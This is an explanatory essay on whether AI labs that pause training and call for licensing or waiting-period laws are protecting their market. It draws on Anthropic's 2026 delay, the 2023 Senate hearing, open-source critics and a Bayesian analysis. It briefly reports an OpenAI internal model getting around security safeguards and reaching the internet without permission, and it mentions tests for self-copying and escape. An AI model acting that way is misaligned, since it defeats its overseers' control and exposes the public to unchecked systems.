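# Does an AI lab that pauses and also demands binding rules look as if it is protecting its market?

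## What is the moat reading, and what can a lab ask for when it pauses?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced that it had delayed a training run for its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used the announcement to ask for a law binding every frontier AI company.

When a company calls its own product dangerous and asks the government to restrain everyone who makes one, people often suspect that it is using safety as a respectable way to hold back its competitors. Investors use the word "moat" for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out of a market. The moat reading is the interpretation that a lab's safety action or policy request serves to shield it from competitors. Critics often call this "regulatory capture," but strictly that term means regulation that comes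 to serve the firms it governs, which can only happen once some regulation exists.

A legal moat would be worth a great deal to an AI developer because technical leads are short. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long, and the price of processing text with AI fell by 97 percent in less than two years. Part of the pressure comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. The research institute Epoch AI puts open models about four months behind closed ones, and they are cheaper. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

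(Many people call these models "open-source". Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, use that word for any model that a developer puts freely online, even under a licence that limits what people may do with it. Computer scientists often use it more strictly.)

### What stops when a lab pauses

A pause is a developer's decision to stop or delay some training, internal use or release of its models. Headlines often blur these three kinds of pause, and Anthropic's announcement included all of them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the company had paused training by moving pretraining, the initial stage, from November to January. It did this to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. Anthropic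 also promised to pause some internal use. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. Finally, it delayed the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that flag harmful requests, get better.

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, had also paused training and a release in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic said no incident prompted its own delay. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

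It matters which activity a lab pauses, because it can continue the others. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in the same month that pretraining of the next model would otherwise have begun. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, emphasizes that the products that earn money now arrived on schedule, and that the delay mostly affected a training run nobody outside the company can see. That is fair, but the delay could well reduce Anthropic's sales later. According to Yeni Şafak, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the quarter before its listing.

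In an essay that announced a pause, Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development" is "both infeasible and undesirable". He was referring to a halt to the whole field. He wants the field to adopt pacing, which means slowing the improvement of AI capabilities without halting it. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, made the same distinction when she told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted and mostly hostile account of the essay, includes her remark.

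### What a lab can ask for

The mildest request is for independent testing, in which someone outside the company examines a model and reports the results. A request for testing or incident reporting is narrow as long as it covers only checks on what developers do and gives the checkers no power to stop them. It remains narrow even if a legislature makes the checks compulsory. Binding rules go further by legally restricting what the lab and its rivals may train, use or release.

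The most straightforward binding rule is licensing, which requires a developer to get the government's permission before it trains or releases certain models. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, discussed this option in 2023.

Any licence law must define which models it covers. One way is to set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's basic arithmetic steps). A law might cover only models whose training took more than, say, 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. The threshold only determines who falls under the rule, not what the rule restricts. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a very large amount of computation as a first test of which models belong to the frontier, but warned that good data and new algorithms can also yield a state-of-the-art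 model. Lawmakers have also used revenue as a marker. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act tie provisions to annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to the legal-analysis site Lawfare.

"Testing" is a slippery word in this debate, because it can name either a narrow request or a binding rule. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared what the heads of the leading labs had proposed by the summer of 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, which would begin with voluntary reviews before release. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day. Both men were asking for outside scrutiny of frontier models, and only Amodei was asking for an immediate veto. (Hassabis's reviews could harden into conditions for entering the market, so his proposal might start as a narrow request and end as a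 binding rule.)

### Four choices

A lab that pauses must decide whether to tell anyone, and what to ask of everybody else.

A lab can pause without announcing it, whether by delaying a run, holding back a model, or keeping a model from its own researchers. Outsiders see an ordinary schedule slip or nothing at all, so they can't interpret the pause as an attempt to protect the lab's market. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company knew when pretraining of the next Claude was due to begin, so nobody could have noticed that it didn't.

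A lab can announce a pause and ask for nothing. Anthropic came close to this on 26 October 2026, when it disclosed in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model to guard against theft of the weights. It listed the delay among the risk factors. According to the news-agency report in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic also warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. It made the disclosure as a warning to prospective shareholders and asked nothing of rivals.

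A lab that pauses can make a narrow request of other labs that doesn't restrain them. For example, it could ask every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a lab. In September 2026, Amodei made a unilateral commitment that Anthropic would admit them. Embedded evaluators can read internal documents, talk to staff and report that a safety test was poor. If they have no further powers, a rival that admits them can still train and release whatever it likes.

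The last choice is to pause and call for binding rules, as Anthropic did in November. The clearest example in Amodei's essay is a required waiting period, which he also calls a speed limit, before a new frontier model may help build the next one. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days, which researchers would spend on safety testing and security. A qualified agency could extend it. The rule is meant to guard against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, each faster than the last, until people no longer understand them. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days and exempts safety work. The legal version would make both Anthropic and its American rivals wait at least four times as long.

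In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes Amodei's reason for asking for a law when a lab can act alone: "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A critic could fully agree and still wonder who gains from the law.

Real announcements mix these kinds of demands. Amodei asked for risk assessments and embedded evaluators alongside the waiting period, and for a rule against training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety keeps up. Such an announcement counts as a call for binding rules because its strongest demand would restrain competitors.

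### Motive, effect and the truth of the warning

People who give the moat reading usually make three claims at once. They say that the lab wants protection from competitors and that the rule would provide it, and they conclude that the lab has exaggerated the danger.

The Hot Air opinion column *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) runs all of this together in a few paragraphs. It begins with the fortune that Anthropic's listing made for the people involved, then argues that Amodei's rules would depend on auditors with ties to the company, and treats his warnings as rhetoric with "a method to this madness". Each step seems to support the next, though that is open to question.

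Suppose a lab proposes a licence for every training run above a compute threshold, and its chief executive privately hopes that this will keep rivals out. The officials who write the rule make the licence cheap and quick to get. Every rival has one within a week, so the rule doesn't protect the lab's market, despite the chief executive's motive. The danger still turns out to be as grave as the lab warned.

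If the executive is instead entirely sincere, but the application keeps a dozen lawyers busy for a year, a small competitor gives up. The rule has then protected the lab, though nobody there wanted it to, and the danger is as real as before. If the executive is sincere and the licence is cheap, but the danger is much smaller than the lab's researchers believed, the lab did exaggerate, but it had no scheme and gained no advantage.

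Because either claim can be true without the other, they need different evidence. For motive, one would look at what executives write to each other and what losses they accept. Effect depends on the text of a rule and on who can comply with it. Axios, for example, says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process, and that startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. If so, that is true whatever Amodei intends. His intentions also have no bearing on whether two complaints from startups are right. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder cited by Freedom Bunker, says that rules aimed at labs with large legal teams let the incumbents "close the club". And according to Lawfare, startups say that revenue thresholds meant to spare small firms do not free them from the burden of compliance.

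Some critics separate the claims. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, notes that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and objects to letting the industry police itself. That objection is about who should have the power to set the pace, and it applies even if the danger is real. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar of Texas goes further and calls for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. He plainly takes the danger seriously and thinks Anthropic's remedy is too weak.

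A lab's self-interest is some reason to doubt its warning. Someone who has only Amodei's word that AI may soon build its own successors should discount it a little, as one would a roofer's opinion that the roof needs replacing. Evidence from other sources reduces that doubt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI. This evidence is not fully independent, since Anthropic invited METR in and, by Freedom Bunker's account, redacted most of what METR considered most informative. Still, unlike Amodei's motives, it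 bears directly on whether AI is speeding up AI research.

### The comparison an answer needs

To find out whether a demand for binding rules makes a pause look self-interested, one has to compare the same pause with and without the demand.

Comparing a demand with no demand, when the lab hasn't paused in either case, gives the wrong answer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and that governments should play a larger part. No pause came with it. If readers called it self-serving, their reaction would show how people judge a company that lobbies. It would show little about how they judge one that has also just accepted a delay, because the delay might make the lobbying easier to believe, or the lobbying might make the delay less convincing.

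The size of the difference matters too, because a pause alone can attract suspicion. In an invented example, 40 of 100 readers suspect a commercial motive when a lab only announces a pause, and 55 do when it announces the same pause and asks for a law. The demand accounts for 15 of those 55 readers, so a critic who blamed it for all 55 would be counting 40 who would have suspected the lab anyway.

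Real cases only approximate this comparison. Anthropic's disclosures in October and November 2026 seem to be the closest pair, since both reported a delay in pretraining but only the November one called for binding rules. Tech Trenches treats them as describing a single delay, "Same fact, two audiences". That is plausible but unproven, because the company's filing did not specify when the delay took place or which model it affected, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported. Even if the delay was the same, the demand was not the only thing that had changed by November. In October Anthropic was warning investors ahead of a listing, in the back pages of a legal document. By 30 November it had been a public company for eleven days and was addressing Congress and the public.

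## What did open-source advocates and competitors say in 2023?

In May 2023, three and a half years before Amodei's November essay, OpenAI asked Congress to license the most powerful AI models. Within two weeks, critics accused AI companies of using the danger to shut out competitors. OpenAI hadn't paused anything when it made the request, so the criticism shows how people read a demand for binding rules that comes without a pause.

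### The Google memo

On 4 May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked Google document about competition from open models, under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Patel and Ahmad (2023) introduced it as one employee's opinion and said they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named the document's author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, and traced his use of the word "moat" to the investor Warren Buffett.

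Sernau thought that open-source developers were overtaking Google and OpenAI while the two companies watched each other. In early March someone had leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, and within weeks hobbyists were running it on laptops. They could also customize it cheaply with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a set of corrections that can be thousands of times smaller than a full update. Sernau estimated that this cost about $100 for the most popular model sizes. He cited a test in which people compared ChatGPT with Koala, an open model from Berkeley that had cost $100 to train. More than half the time, the people preferred Koala or had no preference.

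He concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that open models would overtake Google's and OpenAI's unless the companies changed course. He was too confident that open models would pull ahead, since they still trailed closed ones in 2026, but they did put pressure on prices.

The memo suggests a motive for OpenAI's chief executive, who asked the Senate for licensing twelve days later, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted. Sernau worked for a competitor and did not propose regulation as the remedy. He wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models and cooperate with open developers, because anyone who wanted an unrestricted model could already download one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that summer that he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions.

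### The Senate hearing of 16 May

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside witnesses from IBM and New York University. Senator Dick Durbin told them that he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators for regulation (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

Altman was most specific when Senator John Kennedy asked what the witnesses would do if they were "queen or king for a day". He said he would create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. He would write safety standards with tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. He would also require audits by independent experts, which was a narrower request than the other two.

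Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where the law should draw the line. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though the number would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to define the line by what a model can do, such as changing people's beliefs or behaviour, or helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for systems closer to artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work), not for the models of 2023.

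Altman also said several times that he wanted to spare small developers. When Senator Peter Welch asked how an agency could go wrong, Altman said it could slow American companies while China caught up, or impose a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. He wanted the regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He added that smaller developers would still have to follow some rules, because a smaller model can also cause great harm.

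Senator Cory Booker asked Altman whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control AI. Altman saw both benefits and dangers, and said one benefit was that a small number of frontier labs is easier to watch. Someone who already suspected him of protecting his market could read this as welcoming the concentration that a licence might produce. But he was also describing a real trade-off for any regulator, and he went on to say that consumers need a choice of providers.

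The other witnesses and the senators raised the risk of regulatory capture themselves. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded two AI companies, supported a new agency but warned that it might only appear to act, while its paperwork kept out "the little players". Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Despite his concerns about an agency, Marcus did not doubt Altman's motives. He told the senators that he was sitting next to Altman and that the sincerity of Altman's fears was physically apparent.

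IBM opposed the plan at the same hearing. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, such as those that affect elections. Asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said, "I don't think so", but under questioning she allowed that some tools might need a licence and agreed with Booker that she could imagine a specialized agency. IBM had its own commercial interest, since it sold AI to businesses and rules on use would have let it train models without a licence.

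### The proposals that followed

Six days later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority could inspect the systems of any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources, demand audits, and restrict how widely the developer deployed those systems. Below "a significant capability threshold", companies and open-source projects would need no licence and face no audit.

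The three also suggested an early version of pacing, in which the leading developers could agree, with the new authority behind them, to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. This fits poorly with the view that OpenAI was protecting its market, because the limit as they worded it applied to growth at the frontier, where OpenAI was with GPT-4. A company further back could have kept catching up.

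Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, published its own plan on 25 May. Fortune (2023) reported that the company wanted a new agency, licences for highly capable models, and licences for the data centres that train and run them. Microsoft had a large business at stake. *Governing AI* describes the supercomputer it had built in Iowa for OpenAI's exclusive use, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips. A licensing rule for data centres would have favoured a company that already ran them and could afford to comply. But Microsoft also seems to have expected the suspicion that it was protecting its market. It wanted a separate licence for infrastructure on which AI controls critical systems such as power grids, and said that the operators of those systems could qualify without using a cloud giant "such as Microsoft".

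In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), endorsed a more specific plan, the framework of Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, which included licensing by an independent oversight body. Hawley apparently considered the risk of regulatory capture acceptable.

### Did the companies want protection?

The Economist published *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* on 27 May 2023. According to its subheading, the motive was to hold back open-source competitors. The columnist had just visited Anthropic, where co-founder Jack Clark compared controlling AI to the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 proposal to put atomic weapons under United Nations control.

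In the autumn, investors and rivals began making the same accusation. Bill Gurley, a longtime partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, gave a talk in September about industries that had used regulation to their own benefit, and gave the same warning about AI companies that were asking for rules. Venture investors like him make money when startups displace incumbents. In October Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's Brain research team and now runs a fund that starts AI companies, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying to capture the regulation of their industry. Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models, so a licensing requirement that restricted powerful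 open models would have directly hurt its strategy.

In a later article for Econlib, Samuel Crombie, a startup founder who had worked at Microsoft AI, and Jack Nicastro of the Foundation for Economic Education set out the economic argument behind the charge. They wrote that OpenAI can protect its profits by constantly improving ChatGPT, which is expensive, or by getting the government to reduce the number of new competitors. The cost of chips and talent already makes it difficult to enter the market, they wrote, and requiring a licence would make it nearly impossible.

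This shows that OpenAI could have gained from a licence, but not that it asked for one for that reason. If a financial interest is reason enough to disbelieve Altman, it is also a reason to disbelieve LeCun, Ng and Gurley, who each stood to gain from lighter rules. Altman told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI, which weakens the idea that he sought personal profit, but the company's investors expected a return.

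Hassabis answered LeCun within days. He told CNBC that Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture and that it was important to start discussing how to govern very powerful AI before it arrived. Altman responded to the broader charge in early November, after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. He wrote on X that he favoured regulation of frontier systems, opposed regulatory capture, and did not want the order to slow down smaller companies and research teams. A company that wanted to keep competitors out would have issued the same denials. Altman's May proposal is better evidence, because he described an exemption for small developers before most of these critics spoke.

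### What would a licence do to open models?

Some critics cared more about what a licence would do than about Altman's reasons. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, compared a licence to train a model to a licence to write code, and said it would concentrate power. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI released open image generators, wrote to the same Senate subcommittee that open models improve safety, because outsiders can examine them, and keep the market competitive. Both men ran businesses that depended on open models. But Mostaque had also signed that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so he presumably thought the danger was real.

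Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023) made the most detailed case, in response to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to train models and gives them free software for it.

Howard claimed that nobody can make a general-purpose tool safe. Someone can use a computer to send a blackmail threat, and no manufacturer can prevent this while still selling a computer. He thought the same was true of a powerful AI model. If the law requires developers to guarantee that a model will do no harm, he argued, their only option is to keep the weights private and offer the public a controlled service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. People inside the company can still retrain the model, study its inner workings, use it without restrictions and build a better one with it, so the gap between them and everyone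 else widens. Anyone who wants power then has to get the weights by purchase, theft or infiltration, and the board that grants licences may become the most powerful body in the world.

Most of this argument holds even if every executive involved is honest. It also assumes that the danger could be serious, since weak models would not give their owners so much power. Howard wanted to regulate how AI is used. He proposed legal duties for people who use it in high-risk applications such as medicine, disclosure whenever someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure, and better protection for places such as chemical laboratories.

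Howard's argument is weakest where he claims that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The OpenAI model that reached the internet without permission in 2026 was still internal. Howard could reply that running a model internally is a kind of use, but a rule that begins at public release would not apply to it, and the licence he opposed could cover it.

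Daniel Jeffries, who used to work at the open-source software company Red Hat, made the complaint more bluntly in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*. He accused the founder of Inflection AI and a few other leading figures of trying to stop competition through "regulatory capture like licensing model makers". He recalled that Microsoft had once attacked Linux, the open-source operating system that now powers much of Microsoft's cloud business. Still, he described most people who wanted to restrict open models as well-intentioned and wrong.

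On 31 October, the day before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, Mozilla published a joint statement defending openness in AI. Mozilla makes the open-source browser Firefox and had recently started an AI company. The signatories, who included LeCun and Ng, accepted that open models can be misused, but argued that closed ones can be too, and that hasty regulation could concentrate power in ways that harm competition.

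Altman and these critics could both say that they wanted to protect open source. The disagreement depended on the threshold, and Altman never gave the Senate a number. Suppose Congress had chosen 10^26 FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Meta trained the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens:

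6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The threshold would have been more than 180 times higher. Every open model in Sernau's memo would have been exempt, and a hobbyist who spent $100 adapting one would have been far below the threshold. A company that wanted to suppress the competition of May 2023 would have needed a much lower one.

But the exemption would not have lasted. In July 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it had trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a third of the threshold. Hobbyists who adapt a model need someone else to train and release it first, and Sernau observed that much of the progress in open models rested on Meta's leaked weights. A licensing rule that exempted hobbyists could therefore still slow them down if it stopped Meta from releasing the next base model. Altman did tell Ossoff that the threshold would have to go up or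 down over time, so whether his proposal protected open developers would have depended on the officials who adjusted it.

### Could a government enforce a licence?

In June 2023 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. In their view, the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling, so more people can build one without permission. Licensing would restrain those who obey the law while dangerous models spread anyway. They also worried that if a few licensed companies supplied everyone, a flaw in one model would affect many users at once. Unlike most of the critics, they did not run or finance a competitor of OpenAI.

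Howard agreed that enforcement would fail. Gamers owned the same kind of chips that AI companies used, and together they had more computing power than the AI industry. Volunteers could pool these machines over the internet to train a model, as they had for scientific projects such as Folding@home. A government would have to monitor personal computers to stop this. He thought companies and governments with about $100 million to spend would train powerful models for themselves anyway.

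This seems to undercut the complaint that a licence would protect incumbents from competition, because it can't do that if anyone can train a powerful model at home. Howard would answer that the law still binds people who work in the open, such as a startup that wants customers or a researcher who wants to publish a model's weights. Criminals and foreign governments can ignore it, and a wealthy company can train a model for its own use. In that case the licence would protect the incumbents' market without making anyone much safer.

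However, the two complaints can't both fully apply to the same model. Pooled home computers might be enough to train a model like LLaMA but far too slow for one that needs 200 times as much computation. The objection that a licence would be futile is weaker when training takes a huge data centre, because a government can find the building. The worry about a moat remains, but the licence might also reduce the danger. Altman made a related point when he told Durbin that the supply chain for AI chips and the small number of useful chips gave the United States leverage over developers abroad.

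### What did OpenAI do next?

If OpenAI wanted regulation to protect it from competitors, it would probably have supported rules that burdened its rivals more than itself, especially when a legislature was close to passing them.

OpenAI had begun lobbying in Europe before Altman testified to the Senate. According to documents that *Time* obtained, the company told European Union officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves "high-risk", a category that carries heavy duties under the EU's AI Act. Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he took this back within days. Most companies resist duties on their main product, so this is weak evidence about whether OpenAI wanted regulation to shield it from competitors. It counts slightly against that motive, because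 smaller developers of general-purpose models would have faced the same duties with far less money to meet them.

A better test came in 2024 with California's SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The bill required no licence, but it came close to the standards and audits that Altman had described to Kennedy, and its high threshold exempted small developers, as he had wanted. Many supporters of open models opposed it because they feared that developers such as Meta would be liable for what other people did with their weights. OpenAI faced less of this risk because it kept its weights private.

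OpenAI opposed this bill, though a company seeking protection from competitors should have welcomed it. In August its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

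Altman had asked Congress for a licensing law in 2023, so it was consistent for OpenAI to prefer a federal law to a state one. By 2025 it was no longer pressing for the law he had described. That March it advised the White House to offer AI developers relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. This too is hard to explain as an attempt to protect its market, since startups would have received the same relief. But the same submission described DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, as state-controlled, and suggested restrictions on Chinese models. That fits the accusation well, because the restrictions would have removed a cheap competitor. OpenAI justified them by the risk to security and privacy, which may also be real.

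Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing about competition with China. Fortune (2025) reported that he warned against letting ill-considered regulation slow American AI. When Senator Ted Cruz asked about requiring companies to get government approval in advance, Altman said it would be disastrous, though he had proposed something very similar two years earlier.

This record is evidence against the view that OpenAI was steadily working towards a licence to keep out competitors, since it had two years to pursue one and moved in the opposite direction. It is also evidence against the view that the 2023 proposal was a firm commitment. Altman may have changed his mind as Chinese developers caught up and a new administration took office. He may also have found it useful in 2023 to support regulation in general, while no particular law was close to passing. Blumenthal described this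 habit at the first hearing, when he said that many industries tell Congress, "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules". He added that he sensed a genuine willingness in the witnesses before him. Given what followed, his general remark seems to describe OpenAI better than either his optimism or the theory that it wanted to keep out competitors.

Microsoft's record in 2023 better fits the view that AI companies wanted regulation to protect their market, since the company called for licensing in May and supported a specific licensing framework in September. But neither plan became law, so nobody found out whether a federal licence would have protected Microsoft from competitors.

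### Was OpenAI pausing in 2023?

Some of Altman's statements that spring could be mistaken for the announcement of a pause. In April he told an audience at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. He was correcting an early version of the six-month pause letter, which had claimed that the training was already under way. In May, Hawley asked him whether he would support the letter's moratorium. Altman repeated that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and said that it had no plans to begin in the next six months. (The rush transcript that Hendrix published runs this answer into Hawley's question.)

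He did not present this as a sacrifice for safety. He told Hawley that the letter was framed wrongly and that audits and safety standards mattered more than "a calendar clock pause". He expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and need to stop, but he said it had so far seen no reason not to train the next model. OpenAI had a gap in its schedule and did not commit to how long it would last.

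OpenAI had accepted one real delay when it spent more than six months testing GPT-4 after training it. That probably cost it some revenue, but the delay ended in March, two months before Altman asked for licensing, so it did not show what OpenAI would give up while its rivals kept going. Even the gap before GPT-5 may have been due to a shortage of chips, since Altman told the senators that OpenAI had so few that it would rather people used its products less.

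## Why would a demand for rules change how people read a pause?

In 2023 senators had to judge Altman's request for licences by itself. When a lab pauses and then asks for rules, people have two pieces of evidence about its motives. The lab gives something up by pausing, and the rules might help it recover some of that loss. Probability theory can be used to combine the two pieces of evidence.

### How much should a request count?

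Bayes' rule describes how to revise a belief when new evidence arrives, and it is simplest with odds. If a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a lab is sincere about the danger and a 70 percent chance that it is protecting its market, the odds of sincerity are 3 to 7. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the lab is sincere ÷ chance of the evidence if it is self-interested)

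A request is evidence of self-interest only to the extent that self-interested labs make it more often than sincere ones. If both would make it equally often, the fraction in brackets equals 1 and the request should change nobody's mind, however much money the lab could make from it. Showing that a lab would profit from a licence gives a reason to think that self-interested labs ask for licences, but applying the rule also requires considering how often sincere labs ask, since they might want licences too.

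Here is an invented example. The reader starts at 30 percent. The lab then pauses a training run, which is expensive, so the reader thinks a sincere lab is four times as likely to do it. (The ratio would be lower if self-interested labs expected profits from regulation to pay for the pause.)

3/7 × 4 = 12/7

Odds of 12 to 7 are 12 chances in 19, so the pause raises the chance that the lab is sincere to 63 percent. Next the reader learns what the lab asks of everyone else. Suppose that labs which pause make the following choices:

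| What the lab asks for | Chance if sincere | Chance if self-interested | Chance that a lab which asks for this is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 53% |
| A narrow request | 0.30 | 0.10 | 84% |
| Binding rules | 0.60 | 0.75 | 58% |

The calculation for binding rules is 12/7 × 0.60/0.75 = 48/35, or 48 chances in 83. Both kinds of lab usually ask for binding rules, but self-interested labs do so a little more often. The demand therefore counts against the lab, though it removes only about 5 of the 33 percentage points that the pause had added. A narrow request helps the lab much more, because a self-interested lab gains little from one and seldom makes one.

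However, demanding binding rules left the lab with a slightly better reputation than pausing alone would have, since the reader ended at 58 percent instead of 53.

*Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that if you expect a car advertisement to make you like the car more, you are biased, because you should already have allowed for that effect. If some news would raise your opinion, other possible news must lower it. The table meets this condition because the three results, weighted by how often paused labs make each choice, average 63 percent, the reader's estimate after the pause. A critic fails to meet it if he would treat silence as concealment, a request for testing as public relations and a demand for binding rules as market protection. He expects to trust the lab less whatever it asks for, so he should have trusted it less before it asked. An admirer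 who would find all three reassuring makes the same mistake.

### What would a sincere lab ask for?

Now suppose the reader instead thinks that half of sincere labs would pause and ask for nothing, 30 percent would make a narrow request, and only 20 percent would demand binding rules. Everything else in the example stays the same.

12/7 × 0.20/0.75 = 16/35

After the lab pauses and demands binding rules, the chance that it is sincere is 31 percent, almost exactly the reader's starting estimate, because the pause multiplies the odds of sincerity by 4 and the demand then divides them by 3.75. If the lab had paused and asked for nothing, the chance would have been 85 percent.

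The lab's action and the behavior of self-interested labs are the same in both versions. The only difference is what the reader believes a sincere lab would do. Critics and defenders of the labs disagree partly about that, though they usually argue as if they disagreed only about greed.

Whether people think the lab is sincere depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. A defender could say that a lab which fears a catastrophe would naturally want a law, because its own pause does nothing to make a competitor's model safer. This is close to Amodei's reason for not relying on self-regulation. Someone who agrees with Howard that licences would concentrate power would expect a conscientious lab to ask for something else. And someone who thinks the danger is small will see little reason for a well-informed lab to want such a law, except to hold back competitors.

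The 0.75 estimate for self-interested labs is also open to dispute. It is much too high if these labs usually resist binding rules once a legislature might pass them, as OpenAI did after 2023. If the estimate were 0.30, and the estimate for sincere labs stayed at 0.60, a demand for binding rules would raise the chance of sincerity to 77 percent. One company's record can't establish the right number, but it suggests that the wording and timing of a demand matter. A self-interested lab risks little by supporting regulation in general, but more by supporting a particular bill that is about to pass and would restrain it.

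Two people can also accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the lab is sincere. If one first thought there was a 10 percent chance that it was, and the other thought 70 percent, the pause and the demand would raise their estimates to 26 and 88 percent. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that few people really trust the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. If he is right, many people would start closer to 10 percent than to 70.

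The example oversimplifies by sorting labs into two kinds. The investor Gavin Baker told his followers on X in September 2026 that Amodei was surely sincere and that his proposals would be good for his business, as Olson also reported. Bayes' rule would still work if we added a third kind of lab that has both motives. But people may object to mixed motives for reasons that have little to do with probability.

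### Does a benefit spoil a good deed?

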